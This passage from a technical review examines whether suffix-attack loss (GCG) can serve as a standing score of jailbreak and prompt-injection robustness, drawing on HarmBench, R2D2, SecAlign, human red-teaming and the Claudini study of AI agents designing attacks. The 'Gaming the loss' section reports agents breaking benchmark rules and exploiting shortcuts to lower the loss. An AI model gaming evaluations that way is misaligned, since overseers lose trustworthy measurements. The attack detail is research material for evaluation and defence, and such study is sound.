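A chat template is the fixed text and markers around the user's message. Every row is a setup that a careful researcher might choose. Allowing more characters should only add to the available suffixes, so the best one can't get worse, yet the success rate fell from 77% to 73%. Either the search worked less well on the larger set or the difference is due to chance. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%.

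They also explain how omitting a whitespace token can raise the loss. Some models give high probability to whitespace at the start of an answer. If the evaluator leaves it out of the target, the search has to move probability away from whitespace, which is much harder than moving it away from ordinary words. On Llama-2-7B, this mistake reduced GCG's success rate by 28%. An evaluator who looked only at the loss would have mistaken its high value for robustness.

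A search can also make a model look less robust than it is. Widely used GCG packages don't always remove special tokens and other sequences that a user could never type. A suffix containing them can reach a lower loss than any real message could, so its loss is no longer an upper bound on the minimum loss over permitted suffixes. Beyer and colleagues recommend storing every suffix as the text a user would enter.

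Other sources of noise affect success rates but not the loss. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on about 5.3 million answers and found that how often the judges disagreed varied by attack and model, reaching 25% for some attacks. A loss on a fixed target needs no judge and isn't affected by sampling or repeated tries, which is an advantage for a standing score. It is still sensitive to the template, system message, weight precision and exact target tokens.

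A simpler attack can succeed where a search fails, which is another reason to distrust a failed search. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, tried three versions of a prefilled opening on each of 100 requests. At least one version worked on 22% of requests for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. These rates were up to 82 percentage points higher than in their own GCG runs, so on at least one model GCG succeeded on no more than 17% of requests while prefilling succeeded on at least 90%. GCG may not have missed a working suffix, since prefilling changes a part of the conversation that a suffix can't reach, but its failure didn't show that the model would keep refusing under a different attack.

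### More steps and longer suffixes

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, removed most of this noise by making the forbidden output a single word, "purple". No judge is needed to detect it, and an answer that opens with the target always counts as a successful attack. They trained three small models to avoid the word, using thousands of questions that invited it. With the better of two training methods, all three avoided it on every ordinary test question.

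GCG still broke them, but it needed more room and more time. For one of the three, a model based on Llama-7B, the requirements grew with each round of training:

| Version | Suffix length | Steps | Share of test questions on which the model avoided the word under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 tokens | 100 | Not reported |
| Trained to avoid the word | At least 100 tokens | More than 500 | At most 3.5% |
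| Also trained on GCG suffixes | 300 tokens | 2,300 | 8.7% |

Kim and colleagues optimised new suffixes for the previous version and tried them on the last version, which avoided the word on every question. Only a fresh search against the last version exposed its weakness. An evaluator who always ran 100 steps on a 20-token suffix would have recorded two successful defences.

Extra steps improve the search for the best suffix of a given length, while a greater length adds suffixes that weren't previously allowed. The trained models may have resisted every 20-token suffix. In that case, a high loss at that length would have correctly indicated resistance to those suffixes, but it wouldn't have measured resistance to longer ones.

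The outcome can depend on whether the attack uses the chat template. After training on GCG suffixes, Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted GCG when Kim and colleagues used the same template as in training. When they ran GCG without the template, the model avoided the forbidden word on only 7.7% of questions.

It is debatable whether a defence that only makes the search longer counts as robust. Athalye and colleagues say it doesn't. If two defences are equally robust but one takes ten times as long to attack, they don't count the extra time as added robustness. An evaluator who cares about attackers' limited resources may still want to record that time. The evaluator should then report it explicitly alongside the score, because the loss after a fixed amount of search depends on both the model's robustness and the speed of the search.

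### When AI agents redesigned the search

*Claudini* (2026) tested how much better the search could become. The researchers gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 published attack methods and their results. Each agent repeatedly wrote a new search method, ran it within a fixed compute budget and used the resulting loss to plan the next version. For comparison, the researchers tuned each of the 25 best existing methods with standard automated software, using 100 trials per method.

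The main benchmark tested whether a search could find a 15-token suffix that would produce a random target, a string of ten tokens with no meaning. Because the suffix was longer than the target, a solution was known to exist, as in Zhang and colleagues' check on image attacks. A high loss on this benchmark therefore reflects a weak search rather than a robust model.

After 82 versions, the agent's best loss on Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.12, compared with 1.41 for the best tuned existing method. This is the source of the paper's claim of a tenfold reduction. On new random targets, the results varied much more from model to model:

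| Search method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, the best tuned method on average | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 1.85 |

All four methods had the same compute budget. *Claudini* defines the loss as a sum over target tokens, but its algorithms use the average, which also fits the size of these numbers. On Qwen, version 82's loss was about an eighth of the best tuned method's, but on Llama-2 its loss was higher than that of GCG with default settings. Averaged over the five models, version 82's loss was about a quarter lower than tuned I-GCG's.

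The table shows that ranking models by attained loss can be seriously misleading. Qwen would look the strongest of the five models under default GCG, where its loss is highest, and the weakest under version 82, where its loss is lowest. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.2. Neither ranking measures jailbreak resistance, because random targets don't test refusal and each model's targets came from its own vocabulary. But the reversal shows that one search method can suit some models much better than others. The agent had developed its early versions on Qwen, which probably explains part of version 82's advantage on that model.

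According to *Claudini*, the agents lowered the loss mostly by combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings, without needing fundamentally new algorithms. Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 when it started with the full library of methods, but only 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. Published methods therefore already contained much of what was needed to reach lower losses.

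#### From loss to attack success

The researchers then checked whether the better searches also produced more successful attacks. They tested Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. On 50 test cases for the 70-billion-parameter version, the best of the tuned existing methods made the model output a chosen word 82% of the time. Methods from two agents, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, succeeded every time, although the agents had developed them on smaller, unrelated models with random targets. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the two agents' methods succeeded 84% and 92% of the time.

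In another experiment, the agents developed methods directly against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. They worked with a single harmful request. The researchers then ran each method on 40 other requests:

| Method | Loss on the development request | Loss on the other requests | Success on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
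| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

Loss on the development request was a misleading guide to success rate. The three existing methods had losses of 0.01 to 0.03 and success rates of 30% to 48%, while the agents' methods had losses of 0.13 to 0.30 and success rates of 75% to 80%. Average loss on the other requests ranked all five methods correctly. A standing score therefore needs many requests, which should differ from those used to develop the search.

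This evidence for the loss is encouraging but limited. The five methods attacked one model, and with 40 requests, 75% and 80% differ by only two successes. An appendix to the paper also gives 40% instead of 75% for the method from the agent's first run. If 40% is correct, the methods' order by loss no longer fully matches their order by success rate. Success also meant a wrong safety verdict, not a detailed harmful answer, so a low loss on the target was closer to success than in an ordinary jailbreak.

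#### Gaming the loss

The agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the search. In the first run against the safeguard model, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then used longer suffixes than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and started new runs from the best suffix of earlier ones. The best legitimate loss in the development log was 1.19. Choosing seeds lowered it to 0.60, and reusing earlier suffixes lowered it to 0.03. These tricks didn't help on the held-out requests.

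Testing on held-out targets doesn't catch every shortcut. On the random-target benchmark, the target was short enough to fit inside the suffix, and within eight attempts GPT-5.5 was using it as part of the starting text. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any legitimate method reached on Qwen. On Meta-SecAlign, the same version did worse than the best tuned existing method. The shortcut broke no rule, but the way it lowered the loss was specific to the benchmark.

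An effective attack can also rank poorly after it is adapted for a benchmark. *Claudini* ranked an adapted version of Geisler and colleagues' REINFORCE attack near the bottom, with an average loss of 15.73, although the original had raised GCG's success rate on every model Geisler's team tested. The *Claudini* researchers had removed the attack's harmfulness judge so that every method could compete on the same loss, and they warn that a poor result on their benchmark doesn't mean the original attack is weak.

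### What a long-running score has to hold fixed

A developer who publishes an attained loss each year wants changes in the number to reflect changes in the models. Every setting that affects the search or the target then has to stay the same, and each has a cost:

| Setting | Why it has to stay fixed | Cost of freezing it |
|---|---|---|
| Search method and software version | Changing the method moved Qwen-2.5-7B from the highest loss of five models to the lowest | Misses weaknesses that newer methods would find |
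| Compute budget and random seeds | The Purple Problem models broke only after longer searches | Falls behind what attackers can afford |
| Suffix length and permitted tokens | Longer suffixes broke models after further training | Ignores attacks outside the limits |
| Chat template, system message and precision | Success on one model ranged from 47% to 85% | May stop matching how people use the model |
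| Target | A natural opening for one model is unnatural for another | May make new models look stronger only because they phrase answers differently |
| Requests | Loss on one request gave a misleading order of methods | May no longer cover the harms that matter most |

Some of these settings can't stay identical across models. New models come with new chat templates, so an evaluator can only fix a rule for the template, such as using the developer's official one with a stated system message. The evaluator must also choose whether to fix the number of calculations or the number of search steps. With a fixed number of calculations, a model ten times larger gets roughly a tenth as many steps. *Claudini* allowed ten times as much computation on the larger Meta-SecAlign model as on the smaller one. A fixed number of steps treats models of different sizes more evenly, but the test then needs more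 computation on larger models.

Freezing the search method is the most damaging choice, because the resulting loss becomes a looser upper bound as attacks improve. Updating it breaks the comparison with earlier years. A simple conversion between old and new scores wouldn't repair this, because the change in loss differs between models. Between default GCG and version 82, the loss on random targets fell by 7.35 on Qwen but rose by 0.34 on Llama-2. The evaluator would have to run the new method on the old models, which requires keeping their weights, templates and software. Outsiders can do this with open models but not with a closed model that its developer has withdrawn.

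An evaluator could avoid choosing between a frozen search and an updated one by publishing results from both. The frozen search would show the trend, and the second, updated each year and adapted to the model, would show how low the loss can currently go. Each attained loss remains a valid upper bound on the model's minimum loss as long as its suffix follows the rules, so the evaluator can keep the lowest one found. Updating the search has also become cheaper. *Claudini*'s agents ran on ordinary subscriptions, the most expensive of which cost $200, and each run used five GPUs. *Claudini* argues that withstanding attacks designed this way should be the minimum requirement for any claim of robustness.

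## Does resistance to one kind of attack predict resistance to others?

Even the best suffix search tests a model against only one kind of attack, while a standing score has to represent resistance to many. Resistance to one kind of attack partly predicts resistance to others, and models with very strong or very weak safety training usually stand out under any attack. Among the models in between, GCG's success rate poorly predicts the success rates of other attack families.

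### What "transfer" can mean

Researchers often use "transfer" to mean that a suffix found on one model also works on another. Mazeika and colleagues optimised suffixes on four Llama 2 and Vicuna models together, then tried them on commercial models. The suffixes succeeded on 42.5% of requests to one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22.3% of those to GPT-4 Turbo and 2.6% of those to Claude 2.1. This kind of transfer matters to an attacker who can't see a model's weights, but much less for a standing score, because the evaluator computes the score afresh on each model.

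A standing score depends on whether a model that resists one attack family also resists another, and on whether models rank in the same order across families. Models can rank the same on two attacks even if they resist only one of them. For example, if one attack succeeds on 1%, 2% and 3% of requests for three models, and another succeeds on 60%, 70% and 80%, the order is the same but none of the models resists the second attack, so the order alone doesn't show whether any of them is safe to release.

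Two models can also have the same average robustness but different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared twelve models trained with one data recipe. Their mean vulnerability to adversarial harmful prompts ranged only from 0.463 to 0.512, but different jailbreaks worked on different models. On plain harmful requests, though, their weaknesses were very similar, with a mean corrected correlation of 0.910. Sharing a base model made the most difference on human-written jailbreaks.

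### GCG and other attacks in HarmBench

The 2024 HarmBench comparison is old, but it covers many attacks and models under one set of rules. It gives GCG results for 18 ordinary open models, not counting R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained specifically against GCG. It has no GCG results for the commercial models, whose gradients outsiders can't compute, or for two large open models, Qwen 72B and Mixtral.

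The table shows how similarly pairs of attacks rank these models. It gives Spearman correlations calculated from the published success rates on all 400 text requests, first for all 18 models and then without the three Llama 2 models. AutoPrompt is the older suffix attack that GCG improved on.

| Attack | With GCG, 18 models | With GCG, 15 models | With direct prompting, 18 models | With direct prompting, 15 models |
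|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| AutoDAN | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Human templates | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| TAP | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| PAIR | 0.40 | −0.03 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The Llama 2 models were the most robust of the 18 under every attack in the table, and much of the agreement with GCG comes from them. Without them, GCG and PAIR rank 54 of the 105 pairs of models in opposite orders, about what chance would produce. The correlation of 0.40 for all 18 models is also uncertain. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.73, and that assumes the models are independent, although several are closely related.

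The largest disagreements involve the two Orca 2 models, SOLAR and Vicuna 13B. These are the success rates for three of them, with Llama 2 7B for comparison:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Human templates | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca 2 7B | 46.0% | 57.3% | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 56.8% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 67.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% | 19.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

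Orca 2 7B resisted GCG better than any other model outside the Llama 2 family, but only two of the 18 models did worse than it against PAIR. Vicuna 13B, again excluding Llama 2, was the third weakest against GCG but the third strongest against PAIR. SOLAR's developers took no specific safety measures, and the model gave fewer harmful answers with a GCG suffix than without one, so its middling GCG result reflects an attack that worked badly.

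AutoDAN is the most informative case for a loss-based score because it shares GCG's loss but starts from handwritten jailbreaks. Its success rates correlate at 0.96 with those of human templates and only 0.62 with those of GCG. In these data, the form of the prompt matters more than the objective that guides the search. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a score based on GCG's loss predicts resistance to every attack that minimises that loss.

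Direct prompting ranked the models much as four of the five attacks did, although its correlation with GCG is only 0.55, or 0.22 without Llama 2. This fits Beyer and colleagues' result for their pooled attack suite. But part of the agreement is almost automatic, because many of these models complied with a large share of plain requests, and a template that leaves the request intact will often succeed on the same requests. There is no such overlap for models that almost never comply with plain requests.

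The starting loss might share some of direct prompting's ability to predict resistance to a broad range of attacks, because both use the same unmodified request. An attained loss depends on a suffix search, so it could predict resistance to a narrower range, as GCG does. HarmBench doesn't report starting losses, so this remains a conjecture.

### Training against short suffixes

A more controlled test is to make one model progressively more resistant to GCG and see whether other attacks also succeed less often. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this with five open models in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*. They trained each model to refuse requests carrying GCG suffixes of a fixed length between 5 and 50 tokens, then attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens.

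Their theory predicts that robustness depends on the ratio

√(length of the attack suffix) / (length of the training suffix)

For a model trained on 20-token suffixes and attacked with 100-token suffixes, the ratio of the square root of the attack length to the training length is 10/20, or 0.5. If the attack suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the ratio the same. The proof concerns a simplified linear transformer that solves regression problems, so the experiments are needed to test whether the rule holds for real language models.

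For GCG it did. Across the 48 combinations of training and attack length, the Pearson correlation between the ratio and attack success was above 0.7 on all five models. Fu and colleagues repeated the test with four other suffix attacks. One of them, GCQ, searches greedily without gradients. Another, Zhu's AutoDAN, is a different method from the AutoDAN in HarmBench. Two of the models illustrate the range of results:

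| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BEAST | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| GCQ | about 0 | 0.72 |
| AmpleGCG | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Zhu's AutoDAN | −0.12 | 0.16 |

With 48 points, a correlation must be at least about 0.29 to be statistically significant. On Llama-3-8B, only GCG's correlation was significant. On Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.71 for GCQ, 0.37 for AmpleGCG and 0.13 for Zhu's AutoDAN.

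Some of these low correlations occur even though resistance to GCG carried over to other attacks. Fu and colleagues explain that training reduced the success of AmpleGCG and Zhu's AutoDAN to nearly zero in most cases. If an attack fails at every suffix length, its success rate has almost no variation to correlate with anything, so a correlation coefficient is the wrong tool for detecting this.

BEAST and GCQ still succeeded often enough on some models to show a trend. Fu and colleagues suggest that training against a single attack may not generalise well to unseen ones. The attacks also find different kinds of suffixes, and BEAST's, for example, are more readable than GCG's. AmpleGCG doesn't run a new search against each newly trained target, so its failure is weaker evidence of robustness than GCG's would be.

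Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that don't use suffixes. One was PAIR, and the other was DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario. The table gives success rates on 100 requests:

| Length of training suffix | PAIR, Vicuna-7B | PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84% | 71% | 76% | 89% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% | 39% | 0% |
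| 10 tokens | 48% | 17% | 15% | 0% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

Training on even the shortest suffixes made PAIR much less successful, but longer training suffixes didn't help further. PAIR's success rate stayed between 42% and 55%, and differences that small could be sampling error. Longer training suffixes did generally keep making suffix attacks less successful. A plausible explanation is that any such training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests more firmly, while the extra length teaches it only about suffixes. An evaluator tracking GCG's success would have recorded continued progress after resistance to PAIR had levelled off.

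### Human attackers

No token-level loss describes how people jailbreak a model through conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, experienced red teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat interface, without access to the weights or probabilities. Up to three people could work independently on each request, and each had up to 30 minutes. A jailbreak counted only if both human reviewers and GPT-4o accepted it.

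| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Any of six automated attacks | Multi-turn humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR, a circuit-breaker model | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT, trained against attacks on its internal activations | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA, trained to refuse partway through an answer | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET, a closed circuit-breaker model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

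The three open models ranked in the same order under the combined automated attacks as under human attack, but the gaps between them differed. RR and LAT were tied under GCG and four requests apart under the six automated attacks combined, while humans broke LAT on 24 percentage points more requests than RR. CYGNET looked safer than RR against automated attacks, but humans broke it more often.

The CYGNET reversal is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. The automated results come from the developers' own paper and may have used a different system prompt. The human attackers also had several turns, while the automated attacks had one, and nearly 92% of successful human jailbreaks used more than one turn. We therefore can't tell whether human ingenuity or the extra turns made the difference. Either way, CYGNET's 3% attack success rate under GCG did not mean that it would resist a persistent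 user.

Even attacks made through human conversation differ in which models they work against. The red teamers reported that a wording trick they relied on against CYGNET almost never worked on LAT, so they had to find others.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, compared human and automated attackers more directly, on prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. More than 500 people took part in their competition. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both groups attacked. An automated search, which used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. Much of the human advantage came from having many people try each scenario, while the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

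In the same study, a stronger attack often succeeded far more frequently but left the order of systems unchanged. Gemini-2.5 Pro was tested without a defence and with seven different ones. Depending on the setup, a fixed attack template succeeded in 0% to 30% of cases and the adaptive search in 71% to 100%, and the Spearman correlation between the two sets of results is 0.83. On GPT-5 Mini, the template never succeeded in any of the eight setups, so its results couldn't be used to rank them, but the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases.

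Nasr and colleagues tested jailbreaks on circuit breakers, using a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks. It succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. Its reward combined the perplexity of a target string with a classifier's judgement of harm. This successful attack therefore used target probability, even though the same defence had looked strong in Geisler and colleagues' tests against GCG, which searches for low-loss suffixes. For their prompt-injection search, however, Nasr and colleagues found log-probability "not useful" as a guide and used a critic model's ratings instead.

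### A common factor or separate weaknesses?

These results allow two readings. Safety training may give each model a general level of resistance that almost any score would pick up. Alternatively, each model may have weaknesses to particular attack families that a single objective misses. A simple model of attack success contains both:

success of an attack family = general weakness + weakness specific to that family

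If the specific weaknesses are unrelated and equally variable in every family, the correlation between two families is

variance of general weakness / (variance of general weakness + variance of specific weakness)

Suppose that across a varied set of models, the variance of general weakness is 9 and the other variance is 1. The correlation is then 0.9. General weakness may vary much less among releases from a single developer. If its variance falls to 1 and the other stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.5. This would explain why GCG's agreement with other attacks shrank so much once the Llama 2 models were removed.

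Newer results also fit a mixture. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models separately on PAIR, a set of known jailbreaks called Jailbroken, and requests written in cipher. Across 13 of its models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and four versions of Qwen3.5, the Spearman correlation is 0.93 between PAIR and Jailbroken and 0.71 between PAIR and cipher. Without the Qwen models, which had near-perfect scores on everything, the correlations are still 0.92 and 0.63. This is the best recent evidence for a common factor, but none of the three tests uses suffixes or a target string.

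Models' scores differed between attacks even where their ranking stayed the same. Grok 4.1 scored 99 out of 100 on Jailbroken and 38 on PAIR, while GPT-5 scored 99 and 75. On the Jailbroken scores alone, the two models would have looked equally robust.

The size of the difference between two models can also depend on the attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, one-shot persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. When results for persuasion and TAP were pooled, the success rate was about three times as high on Fable 5.1 (8.19%) as on Fable 5 (2.72%). The rate for Opus 4.8 was between the other two in both comparisons. The most effective attack also differed between models.

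*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and judge throughout. The models differed sharply in overall robustness, and they also differed in which attacks they were vulnerable to. Differences in requests or judges can't explain this.

The common factor is therefore real, but it is most useful for spotting models that are weak in general. A bad score on one attack objective is good evidence of a problem, at least for that kind of attack, but a good score is weaker evidence of resistance because attacks that the objective doesn't cover may still succeed, as human attacks did against RR, LAT and CYGNET.

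## What happens when models are trained to do well on the score?

A good result against one attack is better evidence of general resistance if the developer hasn't trained specifically against that attack. Publishing a score based on the attack gives developers a reason to train against it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

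A developer could end up optimising a GCG-based score in three ways:

- Deliberate gaming: the developer changes the model to improve the number, whether or not jailbreaks become harder.
- Good-faith training: the developer trains the model to resist the prompts GCG finds, or to make the attacker's desired output less likely, and believes that this makes the model safer.
- Selection: the developer trains on something else, but releases whichever checkpoint scores best.

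### Raising the loss while still complying

The GCG loss depends only on the probability of the target string, so a developer can raise the loss by changing how the model words its compliance. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request 30% of the time, and two-thirds of those answers open with the target string, "Sure, here is". The developer then trains the model to replace that opening with "Of course" in all but one case in a billion.

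| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target | 20% | 1 in 5 billion |
| GCG loss | 1.6 | 22.3 |
| Harmful answers with another opening | 10% | 30% |
| All harmful answers | 30% | 30% |

The loss rises by almost 21, but the model is as harmful as before. If it makes the same substitution after every prompt, including prompts with a suffix, the target's probability never exceeds one in a billion, so no suffix can bring the loss below 20.7. A better search wouldn't reveal this, because the minimum loss itself is high. A certified lower bound on the loss would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the model resists jailbreaks. An attacker who aimed for "Of course" would find the model as easy to jailbreak as before.

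The refusal–affirmation logit gap could grow too, because "Of" is not among the eight affirmative tokens on Li and Liu's list. Direct prompting would still produce harmful answers 30% of the time. A target chosen separately for each model, as in AdvPrefix, would probably match the new wording.

In research on attacks, several earlier papers evaluated an attack with the same metric it optimised, which Mazeika and colleagues warn can lead to substantial gaming. They recommend judging success with classifiers that the attack didn't use, and they forbid tuning on HarmBench's test requests. Some target strings for a standing score could similarly be kept private. This would catch a model trained to avoid one published opening, but not one trained to avoid every common opening.

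The experiments below all used good-faith training, so they don't measure how far a developer could deliberately push the loss. On the attacker's side, the agents in *Claudini* took shortcuts that lowered a loss once they ran out of real improvements.

### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG using a form of adversarial training they called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. Running GCG from scratch for every example would have taken far too long, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them throughout training. In each of 500 training steps, they drew eight prompts, ran five steps of GCG on them against the current model, and then updated the model. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

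Each update combined three losses. One was an ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which kept the model useful. The other two applied to the attack prompts:

away loss = −log(1 − p(target | prompt))

toward loss = −log p(refusal | prompt)

The away loss directly opposes GCG because it falls as the target becomes less likely. It has little effect once the target is rare. At a target probability of 1%, the away loss is only 0.01, so making the target rarer can barely reduce it further, although the GCG loss could keep rising from 4.6 without limit.

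The toward loss trains the model to write a fixed refusal. If the model gives that refusal a probability of 99%, all other openings share the remaining 1%, including compliant ones with unusual wording. On prompts like those in training, this keeps the model from replacing "Sure, here is" with "Of course". R2D2 is a fair test of good-faith training because it teaches the model to refuse as well as to avoid the target.

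The training worked very well against GCG. Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B and built on the code for Zephyr 7B, so Zephyr serves as the comparison without adversarial training. These are success rates on all 400 text requests:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 91% |
| Human templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
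| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

Of the 19 open models with GCG results, R2D2 ranked first in robustness against GCG, seventh against PAIR and fourteenth against TAP. On the 200 standard requests, which have no accompanying text, GCG never succeeded against it, while TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time.

The loss accurately reflected R2D2's resistance to GCG. Mazeika and colleagues tracked it during attacks on both models and found that GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2, which is consistent with the attack's low success rate on that model. An evaluator would have been wrong only to treat the loss as a measure of resistance to jailbreaks in general.

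Some of the benefit carried over to other attacks. HarmBench includes seven attacks that optimise tokens much as GCG does, and their average success rate fell from 63% on Zephyr to 3% on R2D2. The average for the other nine methods fell from about 62% to 31%. Halving the success rate of attacks not used in training is a real gain, but a score based on GCG would have suggested that the rate fell more than tenfold.

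#### Refusing because of the suffix

R2D2 also seems to have learned to refuse prompts containing text that resembles a GCG suffix. Mazeika and colleagues tested it on HarmBench's 100 contextual requests, which come with a passage of supporting text. R2D2 gave harmful answers to 48% of the unmodified requests, 21% of those with a suffix that GCG had optimised against R2D2, and none of those with suffixes optimised on other models.

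An attacker would therefore have done better without the suffix. GCG always adds one, so its search excluded the prompt that worked best. An evaluator could guard against this by also recording the starting loss and keeping the lower of the two for each request.

Mazeika and colleagues noted that R2D2 helped least against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested including several kinds of attack in training. Later experiments by Fu and colleagues fit that observation. Training on longer suffixes kept improving resistance to GCG after resistance to PAIR had levelled off.

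### SecAlign and the probability of the attacker's output

A developer can also train on the attacker's objective without running GCG. The best-documented example is a defence against prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who makes a harmful request that the model should refuse. In prompt injection, the user's request is legitimate, but an attacker hides another instruction in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The model should ignore that instruction and carry on with the user's task. The hidden instruction may be harmless in itself, so training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection.

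GCG works for both, because an attacker only has to change the input and the target. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) used a hidden instruction to print the word "Hacked" and counted an attack as successful if the answer began with that word. As in the Purple Problem, the target is everything the attacker wants, so a very low loss means success.

An earlier defence, StruQ, trains the model on inputs with hidden instructions and rewards only the right answer. For an input x, its loss is

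−log p(desired answer | x)

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that this leaves too much open. A classifier with few categories has to make the wrong ones less likely when it makes the right one more likely. A language model can write an enormous number of answers, so making one of them more likely has little effect on the answer the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers:

−log σ(β · [log p(desired)/p₀(desired) − log p(undesired)/p₀(undesired)])

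Here p₀ is the probability before this training, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The model can reduce this loss by making the desired answer more likely or the undesired one less likely. In practice, it mainly made the undesired answer less likely. On Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the undesired answer was about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign, while the desired answer was about as likely under both.

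These two numbers are easy to over-interpret because any exact long answer is improbable. If a model gave each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 25%, the answer's log-probability would be about −139, yet the model might often give similar answers in other words. The figures show that SecAlign suppressed the particular answers it measured, but not how often the model follows hidden instructions.

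Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues also cite GCG's loss as evidence of robustness. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GCG quickly brought the average loss close to zero on both the undefended model and the StruQ version. On the SecAlign version, the loss ended higher than it had started on the StruQ version. The best of three optimisation-based attacks succeeded 97% of the time on the undefended model, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign.

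SecAlign's training data contained only simple handwritten injections, so its resistance to GCG was not a matter of recognising GCG suffixes. But its training objective and GCG's loss are closely related. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, explain the connection with an approximation. Let f(s) be the log-probability of the attacker's target with suffix s, the quantity that GCG tries to raise. After one training step of size η,

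new f(s) ≈ old f(s) − η · (gradient of f(s) · gradient of the training loss)

Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. If they point in similar directions, which is likely when the training discourages the attacker's output, the training step makes the target less likely after that suffix. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition rather than a proof, and it concerns only one suffix at a time. Training can stop every suffix that an ordinary search would try first from working and still leave others that work.

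### Three re-evaluations

#### A mismatch between templates

Yang and colleagues reproduced the original GCG tests and got much higher success rates. The original code had optimised the suffixes with one prompt template and tested them with a slightly different one. With consistent templates, success on Mistral-7B rose from 15% to 88% for StruQ and from 1% to 18% for SecAlign. They describe the mismatch as the likely cause, but they also trained their own copies of the defended models and used 50 test cases instead of the original 208, which may explain part of the difference.

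In the original results, GCG had brought the average loss close to zero on StruQ's Llama-3 model, which should mean that the model nearly always printed the attacker's word. Yet the reported success rate was 4%. Comparing the two could have exposed the error, and in this case the loss was the better indicator.

#### More varied instructions

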